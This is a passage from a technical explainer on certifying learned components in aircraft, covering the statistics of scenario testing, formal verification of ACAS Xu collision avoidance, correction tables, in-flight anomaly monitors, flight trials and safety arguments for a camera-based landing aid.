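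Suppose the listed edge conditions occur in 1 flight in 10,000, and 1,000 random runs within those conditions bound the failure probability there at 0.3%. The conditions then cause failures in at most 0.0001 × 0.003 of flights, or 3 in 10 million. Without the suite, the developer could not have ruled out a failure every time the conditions occurred, or in 1 flight in 10,000. The suite therefore lowers the upper bound on failures from these conditions by a factor of more than 300.

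Suppose a condition nobody listed, such as smoke drifting across the runway from burning fields, occurs in 1 flight in 100,000 and the network fails in half of those flights.

| Conditions | Share of flights | Failure probability | Failures per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed edge conditions | 1 in 10,000 | at most 0.3%, from 1,000 clean runs | at most 0.3 in a million |
| Unlisted condition | 1 in 100,000 | 50%, unknown to the developer | 5 in a million |
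| Ordinary conditions | nearly all | at most 0.1%, from 2,995 clean runs | at most 1,000 in a million |

The unlisted condition is one-tenth as common as the listed conditions but contributes at least 17 times as many failures. It would match their maximum even if the network failed in only 3% of the flights that met it. Running 10,000 edge scenarios instead of 1,000 would lower the combined maximum for the first two rows from 5.3 to 5.03 in a million.

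The table also shows that an edge suite cannot make up for weak evidence about ordinary flights. The 0.1% in the last row is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, but the developer would need about ten million runs without a failure in ordinary conditions to bring that limit down to 3 in 10 million.

The shares are also estimates. If an operator adds routes on which the listed conditions occur in 1 flight in 1,000, the largest possible contribution of those conditions rises tenfold, even though the network and the test result are unchanged. A developer who quotes a rate per flight should therefore say which routes, seasons and years the operational profile comes from.

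### Whether passing hard cases implies passing easy ones

Results from an edge suite extend to ordinary flights only if a system that passes hard scenarios will also pass easy ones. This inference works well for structures, since a wing that carries one and a half times the highest expected load will also carry a smaller one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, accept it where the system behaves continuously and engineers can identify what stresses it. They say that software normally lacks both properties, because it fails on specific combinations of events that are hard to foresee.

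For a learned component, the argument is sound if three things are true:

- Tests at several levels show that errors grow steadily as the condition gets harder.
- The hard scenario contains every feature of the easy one that could cause a failure.
- The same network and the same code handle both scenarios.

Passing a hard scenario can be evidence that a system would pass easier ones. If a landing aid's errors grow steadily as haze cuts visibility from 10 kilometres to 2, with the same runway and light, a pass at 2 kilometres is good evidence that it would also pass at 5. This reasoning often doesn't hold for collision avoidance. ACAS Xu, for example, chooses between 45 networks, so a difficult encounter may use a different network from an easy one.

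A shadow caused TaxiNet's failures on clear afternoons, and cloud weakened that shadow while darkening the scene. A tester who considered dark cloud the harder case, and ran the afternoon scenarios only under cloud, might have passed the network and wrongly assumed that clear afternoons were safe.

People also decide which scenarios to call hard. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that when a tester adds cases meant to be difficult and the software passes them all, those cases may not be difficult for the software. The tester can check by running the suite on an earlier, weaker version of the network. If that version fails no more often on the "hard" scenarios than on ordinary ones, the label is probably wrong.

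Passing hard scenarios is still some evidence that a system will pass ordinary ones, because a general weakness, such as poor accuracy in locating corners, would probably show up in both. But ordinary scenarios are usually the easiest to simulate and to compare with real flights, so a developer has little reason to infer the results instead of testing the system in them.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

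A developer relying only on failure-free operation would need about three billion hours of it to show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, if one critical system meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

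Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Systems that receive few inputs are faster to test. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days, but a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second.

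They also considered whether a developer could fix faults as they are found, plot the improvement and extrapolate from it. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the mean time to failure by a factor of only 3.6. Common faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find.

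Redundancy doesn't remove the problem, because testing is unlikely to reveal whether redundant programs fail independently. If two separately developed programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found far more joint failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Two networks trained on the same images could easily share a weakness too.

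Computing power has changed part of this argument since 1993. Ten thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, could complete three billion hours in about three and a half years. That might be feasible for a collision-avoidance network, which needs no images. But the simulator would have to accurately model events that occur once in a billion hours, and no flight programme could check that.

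The problem is smaller for the functions that authorities now consider for learned components. Showing that a function meets the target for major failure conditions, 10⁻⁵ per hour, takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred simulators running in real time could finish in 125 days. The target for minor conditions, 10⁻³ per hour, takes about 3,000 hours.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top integrity level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation's software standard relies instead on the development process. Littlewood and Strigini criticise the aviation approach because it requires a very low failure probability and then accepts evidence that cannot demonstrate it. They prefer to design the surrounding system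 so that the software does not need to be so reliable, and mention UK nuclear guidance that forbids assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

The zero-failure bound means that a system that fails in 0.3% or more of runs would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once in the test. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the tested system fails in less than 0.3% of runs. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs Bayesian statistics, which starts from a probability assigned before the test, called a prior, and updates it with the result.

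Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a test without failures shows when the assessor starts from a particular mathematical representation of ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000, and it would have to run for a billion hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Testers who can run only 1,000 hours but want to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million must have believed nearly that before testing began.

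Assessors usually know something about a system before testing, but rarely enough to justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the part they can defend. In a worked example by Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that a system fails in no more than 1 run in 100,000, and states nothing else. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

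For a claim that the failure probability is below b, the least favourable prior puts the 75% exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% just above b. With θ for the 75% and ε for the 1 in 100,000, the lowest justified confidence after n clean runs is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The assessor may instead want the chance that the next runs will also pass. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the least favourable answer to that question. With the same 75% statement, the two methods give these lower limits:

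| Claim | Before testing | After 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability below 0.3% | 75% | 98% |
| Failure probability below 0.01% | 75% | 77% |
| The next 1,000 runs will all pass | 74% | 92% |

A thousand clean runs therefore strongly support a modest claim but provide almost no support for a demanding one. Raising confidence in the 0.01% claim to 95% would take about 20,500 clean runs. The zero-failure bound would require almost 30,000, so the prior evidence reduces the testing needed by about a third.

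The least favourable system also differs from row to row. For the 0.01% claim, it fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 runs. For the claim about the next 1,000 runs, it fails about once in 1,300, often enough that it may well fail in those runs but rarely enough to have had a fair chance of passing the test. Salako and Muhammad point out more generally that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, so an assessor cannot reuse one cautious prior for every question.

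All these figures depend on the initial 75%. Salako and Muhammad list acceptable grounds for such a belief, including successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical about process evidence. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and an assessor starts from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, but each project must have achieved the required reliability, which may take years of service to establish. Learned components in aircraft have hardly any such record, so a developer would struggle to defend even 75% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000.

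Clean runs can also reduce confidence in a system if the assessor has doubts about the test. Suppose the assessor gives a 75% probability that the system fails once in 100,000 runs, 24% that it fails once in 10,000, and 1% that it is unsafe but the test cannot reveal its failures. The probability of the one-in-100,000 rate rises to 97.5% after 50,000 clean runs, then drops to 79% after 300,000. After 500,000 it is 34%, because a system with that rate should have failed about five times, and the most likely explanation is now that the test cannot reveal the system's failures.

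Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall in their more general model, and suggest that the cases may be too easy or that failures may go undetected. The fall does not occur if the assessor has good reason to think the software might be perfect, as with a very simple reactor protection system. Salako and Zhao do not expect perfection from the machine learning in self-driving cars, and there is no reason to expect it from a runway-detection network. The effect is negligible at 1,000 runs, but a developer who plans hundreds of thousands should first test the checks themselves.

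### Measuring detection power

A suite's detection power is the chance that it would reveal a fault if the fault were there. The higher it is, the more reassuring a clean result should be. Two suites can differ in detection power even if both contain 1,000 scenarios. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a network has a serious fault. If a suite would reveal such a fault 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.4%. If it would reveal one only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 15%.

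Testers can measure detection power by planting faults. They train one copy of the network without afternoon images, train another with runway corners shifted by a few metres, and add a delay to the code that processes a third copy's output, then run the suite on each. If the suite exposes 18 of 20 faulty copies, the measured power is 90%, or at least 72% at 95% confidence. The planted faults should be subtle, because almost any suite will expose a network that fails everywhere.

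A fault can also be active in a scenario without causing a failure. Stefani and colleagues cite a model of conventional software in which a test reveals a fault only if the test executes the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. In a closed-loop test, the wrong output must also push the aircraft past a limit, so a suite can detect more faults if the tester records output errors as well as limit breaches.

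Faults in earlier versions of a network are more realistic than planted ones because nobody introduced them on purpose. For a taxiing network, the original TaxiNet would be a good test of the suite. A suite that found no failures in it would have missed both the runway-crossing fault and the shadow fault. The test is fair only if the suite was written without using those faults, since a developer who adds a scenario for every past failure will find those failures again.

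As a further check, a separate team draws 200 new scenarios from the same ODD table after the developer has finalized the suite, and runs them on the network that passed. If three fail, the original suite missed something, and the team can examine what the three have in common. If none fails and the team drew them at random, the failure probability for such scenarios is below 1.5% at 95% confidence. Scenarios drawn from the ODD table still miss anything the table omits, so people who have not seen it should write at least some of the new ones.

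### Why a reused suite loses value

Scenarios used for retraining are no longer an independent check on the network. If the images from GL-014 are in the training set, the network may have learned to handle reflections, or it may have memorised where the corners of that one runway appear in that light. Only tests on new scenarios, with a different runway and sun angle, can distinguish the two.

A fix can also cause new faults. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a system, and that confidence in a fix comes from running the system for a long time afterwards without failure. Cautious testers therefore count only the clean runs since the last change. This matters especially for neural networks, because retraining can change every weight. Retraining TaxiNet with extra images of the runway crossing, for example, lowered its overall pass rate.

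Testing several networks on the same suite can weaken its evidence, even if no scenario enters the training set. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate networks, each with a true failure probability of 0.3%, on 1,000 random scenarios. Each network has a 5% chance of passing them all. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one network passes them all, and the developer can then present that network as having a perfect record. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on one test set needs careful control because it can invalidate the guarantees.

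If the developer chooses all 20 candidates before testing any of them, requiring each network to pass 2,000 runs instead of 1,000 solves the problem and keeps the bound at 0.3%. No simple correction exists if the developer looks at each result before deciding how to change the next network, because the changes may be tailored to peculiarities of the suite.

Developers can avoid this by keeping two suites. They use one for development and retraining, and another team holds the second until a version is ready for release. Each opening of the second suite should be recorded. If the network fails and the developer studies the failures, those scenarios move to the development suite and the other team prepares new ones. The old scenarios remain useful for checking that a later version has not lost an ability.

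### What a report of "N scenarios, no failures" should state

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) lists what counts as sufficient verification as an open research question for airborne machine learning. Because there is no agreed threshold, a report needs enough detail for readers to apply their own. The entries below are invented examples for the landing aid with 3,543 runs.

| What to state | Example entry |
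|---|---|
| Exact system | Network version 3.2 and its position code, on the flight computer; no changes during the test |
| ODD and exclusions | Issue 3; no night landings; 14 scenarios untested because the simulator cannot draw patchy snow |
| Number and origin of runs | 40 from the hazard analysis, 508 from a covering array, 2,995 random approaches |
| Shared features | Random approaches at 1,850 runways, with no more than three at any one |
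| Pass criteria | Limits attached; written and dated before the first run |
| Every outcome | 3,489 ordinary passes and 54 correct refusals; 9 invalid runs, all repeated and included in these totals |
| Smallest margin | 1.2 m, in GL-014 |
| Test of the checks | All 30 recordings of known failures flagged; runway coordinates surveyed independently |
| Evidence for the simulator | 59 matched flights with the same pass/fail result; none with the sun below 10° |
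| Failure probability claimed | Below 0.1% in simulation at 95% confidence, from the random approaches only |
| Operational profile | Two years of one operator's approaches, all seasons |
| Detection power | Suite exposed 18 of 20 faulty networks |
| Earlier use of the scenarios | Hazard and array scenarios run on four earlier versions; random approaches drawn for this version; none used in training |
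| Searches for failures | Five searches of 1,000 runs each; lowest margin 0.9 m |

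## Evidence that covers what the scenarios leave out

A scenario suite tests individual conditions. If a landing aid passes with the sun at 3° and at 4°, the tester still has no result for 3.5°, and more runs will not cover a condition missing from the ODD table. Some evidence does not depend on choosing the right scenarios. A developer can prove a property for every input in a region, check every input if there are finitely many, monitor the inputs in flight, or collect results from flights in conditions that nobody selected.

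### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification uses the network's weights, which the search methods described earlier do not use. A program called a solver takes the weights, a range for each input and a property that the output must have. It tries to prove that the property holds for every combination of inputs in those ranges, or to find a combination that violates it, called a counterexample.

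Consider a tiny network with one input x, which lies between 0 and 2, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose y must stay below 1.5. The solver first calculates a range for each neuron separately. h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y can be at most 2. This bound is too high to prove the property, but it isn't a counterexample, because no single x makes h₁ equal to 2 and h₂ equal to 0. The solver therefore splits the range at x = 1, where h₂ starts to rise. Below 1, y equals x and is at most 1. Above 1, y is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many values of x.

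If the limit had been 0.9, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0.95. A solver can also run out of time or memory and leave the question undecided. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Solvers can quickly discard nearly all of them in a small network, but the work grows steeply with the size of the network.

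A proof about a single network output does not cover a whole flight. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues therefore verified ACAS Xu in a closed loop. They began with every possible aircraft position in a rectangle 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long. Their programs calculated which advisories the network could issue anywhere in the rectangle and split the rectangle into one part per advisory. They then moved each part forward by two seconds of flight and repeated the process. If no part ever comes within 500 feet of the other aircraft, no starting point in the rectangle leads to a near collision.

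The programs describe each set of positions as a star set:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

Here c is a central point, the v's are directions, and the α's can take any values that satisfy certain linear limits. When a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, the program replaces c with Wc + b and each v with Wv, and the limits on the α's stay the same. A neuron that switches on or off adds one more limit. The aircraft's curved motion does not fit this form exactly, so the program encloses the true set in a slightly larger one. If the larger set stays clear of the other aircraft, the real aircraft does too. If it touches the danger zone, the added margin alone may be the cause, so the result is undecided.

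The researchers tested ten encounters, including overtaking, converging from either side and meeting head-on. Two tools, NNV and nnenum, each proved that none of the ten could end in a near collision. An older method had verified only 75% of the starting area in encounters where the other aircraft came from the side. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, an earlier version of the study by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, reported that NNV ran out of memory when the other aircraft approached from behind and both position coordinates were uncertain.

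On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took 39 hours. In 172 seconds, the same computer could have run about 520,000 ordinary simulations, but these would still have left gaps between their starting points.

The proofs cover only five of the 45 networks, those for aircraft already at the same altitude. In the proofs, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the network receives exact positions. The ten rectangles cover a small part of the domain, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not intend complete coverage. Formal verification removes the gaps between test points, but somebody still has to choose the regions and may leave out an encounter.

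The aircraft model matters too. In two of the ten encounters, the tools predicted different paths for the aircraft. With the intruder behind, the paths were up to 1,100 feet apart sideways, more than twice the separation the proof had to establish. The researchers suggest that small differences in how each tool calculated the aircraft's motion had built up. Both paths were safe by a wide margin, but with a small margin, the result of the proof could depend on which tool was used.

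### Proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases for small drones

Irfan, Julian and colleagues obtained all three outcomes in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, using an early prototype of ACAS sXu, a relative of ACAS Xu for small drones. They trained 50 networks to imitate the prototype's table. They then grouped the inputs into blocks within which the table always gives the same advice, and used a solver to check whether the network gave that advice throughout the block.

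The analysis sampled about 1% of the blocks for 45 networks, leaving out five whose only correct output was "clear of conflict". The solver reached a result for all 36,375 blocks, although three needed 96 processor threads, and it found counterexamples in every network. The median network gave the right advice in 99.66% of the volume checked, and the worst in 67.03%. These percentages probably overstate the networks' accuracy, because the blocks exclude the borders between advisories, where small errors are most likely to change the advice.

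The researchers next checked whether this wrong advice could cause a near collision. They divided all possible positions and headings into cells and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach. With 6.86 million cells, the result was inconclusive. With 34.6 million, they proved that the two aircraft would be at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reached the same altitude. The networks' errors therefore could not cause a near collision, provided that the intruder flew straight, both aircraft kept one particular speed and the drone turned at exactly the commanded rate.

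| Error allowed in the turn rates | Separation proved | Result, with a limit of 500 ft |
|---|---|---|
| 0° per second | 1,000 ft | Proved safe |
| 0.1° per second | 819 ft | Proved safe |
| 0.2° per second | 475 ft | Undecided |

Irfan and colleagues note that the last row does not show the system is unsafe, because the enlarged sets may have caused the overlap. For aircraft that start at the same altitude, the proof held even with an error of 0.5° per second. Still, a real drone in gusty wind could easily miss its commanded turn rate by 0.2° per second. The paper gives the strong turn as 3.0° per second in its description of the system but 3.5° per second in the model for the proof. This may be a misprint, but readers need to know which figure the calculation used.

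### Two Boeing networks, and the difficulty with images

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues at Boeing and Imperial College London applied one solver to two very different networks in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*. One network predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground, and breaks off the landing if the probability exceeds 75%. It has eight inputs (position, heading and speed for the aircraft and the vehicle) and two layers of 128 neurons. The solver solved every query about this network in less than a second.

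The researchers took 50 safe situations and 50 collisions that the network had predicted correctly, and tested whether small changes to the inputs could reverse the predictions. At the largest change they tried, the solver proved that all 50 safe predictions and 45 of the 50 collision predictions would stay the same. It found counterexamples for the other five, but these may not be mistakes. A slower vehicle may no longer be in the way, in which case the changed prediction would be correct. When the researchers varied one input at a time, the vehicle's speed produced the most counterexamples. The property they had tried to prove was too strict, because it required the prediction to stay the same even if the change in input prevented the collision.

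The other network classifies objects in camera images as vehicles, people or something new. Each image has 195,075 input values and the network has about 100,000 neurons. The researchers had to rewrite part of the solver before it could handle a problem of this size. They then asked whether the label of 20 correctly classified images would survive a small change in every pixel value:

| Largest change in each value | Proved unchanged | Counterexample | Undecided after two hours |
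|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An ordinary 8-bit camera records 256 levels of brightness, so its smallest step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only change that the solver proved harmless for all 20 images is about 40 times smaller than this step, so in practice the proof covers little beyond the 20 images themselves.

Even a much faster solver would need someone to specify the right region of inputs. For collision avoidance, a phrase such as "intruder 2 to 3 miles ahead" translates directly into input ranges, but nobody has a formula that turns "sunlight reflected off a wet runway" into pixel ranges. Letting every pixel vary a little produces faint noise, which looks nothing like glare. If the developer widens the ranges until they include the reflection in scenario GL-014, the ranges also include images with no runway,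 and no network could give the correct answer for every image in the region.

Simple effects are easier to verify. A change of contrast and brightness replaces each pixel value p with a·p + b, so the solver needs to vary only a and b instead of 195,075 separate values. Kouvaros and colleagues mention recent work on such changes. A proof could cover all values of a and b within chosen limits, but only for one runway photograph.

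### Storing every input that the network gets wrong

If a system has a finite list of possible inputs and a known right answer for each, the developer can simply try them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, the VerticalCAS system discussed earlier. The construction has three steps:

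1. The developer trains networks to imitate the original table of advisories.
2. A program runs the networks on every input in the table and stores each input for which they give the wrong advisory, together with the right one.
3. In flight, the system looks up the current input in this list of corrections. If the input is there, the system issues the stored advisory, and otherwise it uses the network's.

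The combination, called a Safety Net, matches the original table for every listed input however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a longer list.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | about 2.15 million | about 36.5 million |
| Inputs the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

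A system based on the table alone needs at least 4,096 MiB, too much for current aircraft computers. The list of corrections makes up nearly all of the VCAS total, and the researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB.

Contrary to usual practice, the researchers trained and tested the networks on the same inputs. They did not mind if the networks memorised them, because no input on the list is unseen. They argue, based on their own reading of EASA's objectives, that the check therefore meets the objective of limiting errors on unseen data, with an error of exactly zero.

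Real aircraft also fly between the listed positions, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed input. The guarantee does not show that the answer for the rounded input is right for the true position. HCAS has 41 values for the direction to the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5°. For an aircraft 10,000 feet away, that moves its position sideways by almost 800 feet, more than the 500 feet that define a near collision.

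Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design by another team that avoids this problem by combining the list with a solver. That team divided a reduced version of ACAS Xu into 304,000 boxes and kept the table's entry for every box in which the solver could not prove the network correct. This covers every point inside the boxes, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude.

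Both designs also rely on the original table being correct, so the finished system will repeat any bad advice the table gives. Bad advice is a real possibility. When Irfan and colleagues allowed a turn-rate error of 0.1° per second, they could prove a separation of only 410 feet for the table, compared with 819 feet for the networks that imitate it. Correcting those networks to match the table everywhere might have reduced the separation they could prove.

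The full ACAS X systems are far larger than HCAS and VCAS. HCAS uses one fixed speed for both aircraft, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the part of the full ACAS Xu that one HCAS network covers would have about 1.2 billion inputs instead of 53,792. They do not present their sizes as a forecast for a certified product.

The method cannot work for a camera. The number of possible 8-bit images of the size in the Boeing study has about 470,000 digits, and no table gives the correct answer for each. Storing only the images on which the network is known to fail would not help either, because the next approach would never produce exactly the same pixels.

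### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in flight

A developer who cannot check every image in advance can add a monitor that checks each one as it arrives. Cima and colleagues describe several ways to detect images unlike the training data. The simplest compares flight data, such as altitude and time of day, with the ODD. Another measures brightness, contrast and texture, either across the whole image or in parts of it, because glare in one corner may hide an aircraft even when the image's averages are normal. A third uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. It accurately rebuilds images similar to those it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

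All of these are statistical tests, and they produce both false alarms and misses. An image with normal brightness and contrast may still contain something absent from the network's training data. Correcting an image before testing it can make the tests less reliable, because brightening a dark photograph brings it into the permitted range without restoring the lost detail.

Suppose 1 approach in 1,000 contains unfamiliar images, and a detector catches 90% of these approaches and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 approaches, it gives 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones, and misses 10 unfamiliar approaches. About eleven of every twelve warnings are false, so crews may start to ignore them. If the developer makes the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will miss more unfamiliar approaches.

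For a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft, Cima and colleagues class the complete loss of the function as minor if the crew knows about it, but as hazardous if the crew does not know and another aircraft is a threat. On the scale for large aeroplanes, the permitted rate of hazardous failures is 10,000 times lower than that of minor ones. Conventional software that smooths the network's output over several images does little to reduce this risk, because smoke or a dirty lens can affect every image for minutes.

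The detector therefore needs its own tests. Catching 29 out of 29 unfamiliar approaches drawn at random would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of them. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would require catching 299 out of 299. But nobody can draw at random from conditions that nobody has thought of. A tester can get closer by withholding a whole type of condition, such as smoke, while the developer builds the detector, and then measuring how often the detector flags it. The tester should report a separate miss rate for each type. Cima and colleagues ask developers to quantify the remaining probability that unfamiliar data goes undetected, but the public version of their report gives no measured rate.

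Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss errors on familiar ones. For example, a network trained with runway coordinates 12 metres too far to the left makes the same error on ordinary images. But the taxiing system that He and colleagues studied had trained only on morning images, so such a detector might catch its trouble with afternoon shadows.

### What happens after the alarm

Once the monitor raises an alarm, something else has to take control of the aircraft. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental taxiing system in which the monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far from the centreline, a conventional vision program disagrees with the network, or an autoencoder flags the image as unlike the training images. The designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety. The other two checks are more convincing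 because they do not depend on the training images.

Some engineers would go further and accept a less thoroughly checked network if a simple, well-tested monitor and fallback surround it. The standards body ASTM has published a practice of this kind for unmanned aircraft, which EASA had not recognised as a means of compliance when Cima and colleagues wrote. Cima and colleagues raise four objections to relying on it in general:

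- A safe fallback may not exist. An aircraft that stops on a runway is in danger from the next one to land.
- Recognising the danger can be as hard as the original task, for example when the monitor must notice that another aircraft has entered the runway.
- Switching from one controller to another can create new hazards.
- A monitor can report that the network has failed but cannot make the network do its job.

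They propose instead giving the network the smallest possible task, such as finding aircraft in single images, and leaving tracking to conventional code. The network, the tracking code and the detector should then together meet a high assurance level, with no reduction for having a fallback. This is the safer position for a landing aid because its usual fallback is the pilot's own view of the runway, and in GL-014 the pilot faces the same reflection as the camera.

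Edge scenarios can also test the fallback. In the glare scenario, the tester can force an alarm at different heights and check whether the crew or the backup system still has time to break off the landing.

### Flight trials and service records

Test flights include effects that no simulator reproduces and conditions that no scenario list contains, but each flight costs far more than a simulated run. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports on a joint project in which the FAA and Daedalean studied a camera-based landing system. The FAA made the 140-page report public in May 2022, according to *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* in Future Transport News.

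Part of the flying took place in Florida in March 2021. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021) presents Daedalean's video of eight landings, each labelled by whether the runway was in the network's training data. The labels make the trial more informative, because success on a familiar runway may be partly memorization. But all eight landings took place in one state on one day, so the unfamiliar runways were seen in the same season as the familiar ones, and probably with similar light and vegetation.

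Even if all 18 of the difficult approaches that Daedalean's chief executive described succeeded and were a random sample of such conditions, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate would be 15%. These approaches are mainly useful for revealing large problems early and providing recordings for checking the simulator.

Later trials used other aircraft and tested other functions. *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean's AI-Based Visual Awareness System* (Warwick) reports that the system detected other traffic at distances of up to 2.5 nautical miles in tests with two helicopters. At a combined closing speed of 300 knots, that distance gives 30 seconds of warning. A safety assessment would also need the shortest detection distances and the number of aircraft the system missed, because 2.5 nautical miles is only the best result.

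AIN's *Eclipse Flight Tests Daedalean Visual Awareness System* (October 2024) described trials on an Eclipse jet. A certified version would have more cameras than the test aircraft, with two on the nose and one on each wingtip to cover 226°. The test flights would therefore provide no direct evidence about the wingtip cameras, which would be subject to vibration and wing bending that a nose camera is not.

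Service records can cover more landings than trials can. An airline could install a landing aid, leave its output unused during flight, and afterward compare that output with the position from an approved landing system. If 50 aircraft each land four times a day, they make 73,000 landings in a year. If unlisted smoke is as common and as harmful as in the earlier example, there is a 52% chance that at least one aircraft encounters it that year and a 31% chance of recording at least one failure.

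Such a record is an open-loop test, because the landing aid does not steer the aircraft. It also covers only the airline's own routes, and it must start again with each new version of the network. The comparison must be automatic, since nobody would notice a 12-metre error in a display that no pilot is using.

### Combining the evidence in a safety argument

A safety argument is a claim about the aircraft, divided into smaller claims that are each supported by evidence. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods for machine learning which concluded that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. They also describe a published safety argument for the ACAS Xu design with stored corrections. Its central step is to treat the original table as the specification, so exact agreement with the table counts as complete verification of the network.

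The separate claim that following the table keeps aircraft apart needs different evidence. A suite of encounters can help if the tester judges each run by the distance between the aircraft instead of by agreement with the table. Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X prototypes used this measure and found near collisions even though the software followed its design.

For the camera-based landing aid, no table or proof can establish the main claim, so the argument depends on the suite, the random approaches, the monitor and the flights. Multiplying their failure rates can make the risk look too low. In the earlier example, smoke caused 5 failures in a million flights. A monitor that catches 90% of unfamiliar images would reduce this to 0.5 in a million, but only if smoke is as easy to detect as the images in the monitor's own test. Thin smoke looks much like haze, which the ODD includes. If the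 monitor accepts it as haze, the rate stays at 5 in a million.

Multiplication is safe only if whatever causes the network to fail does not also make the monitor miss the failure. Different kinds of evidence often share a source, and an error in that source affects all of them:

| Shared source | How the same error spreads | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| ODD table | A condition missing from the table is also missing from the suite, the monitor's tests and the flight plan | Service in many regions; scenarios by people who have not seen the table |
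| Runway coordinates | The network learns the error, and the tests accept it | An independent survey |
| Table of advisories | The network and its corrections repeat bad advice | Encounters judged by the distance between the aircraft |
| Model of the aircraft | The suite and the proof both assume a turn that the aircraft cannot make | Measured turns in flight |
| Sunlight | Glare affects the camera and the pilot who should notice its error | A position check that does not depend on sight |

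The FAA is also studying how such an argument might support the most critical functions. Its research report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) concerns a system at assurance level A, which the authorities do not yet accept from applicants. The report uses the Overarching Properties, an approach for judging whether the developer has defined the right behaviour, whether the system behaves that way, and whether anything else it does is harmless. An edge-scenario suite mostly addresses the second question. An incomplete ODD table is a failure to define the right behaviour, so a developer cannot make up for it by adding runs from the same table.

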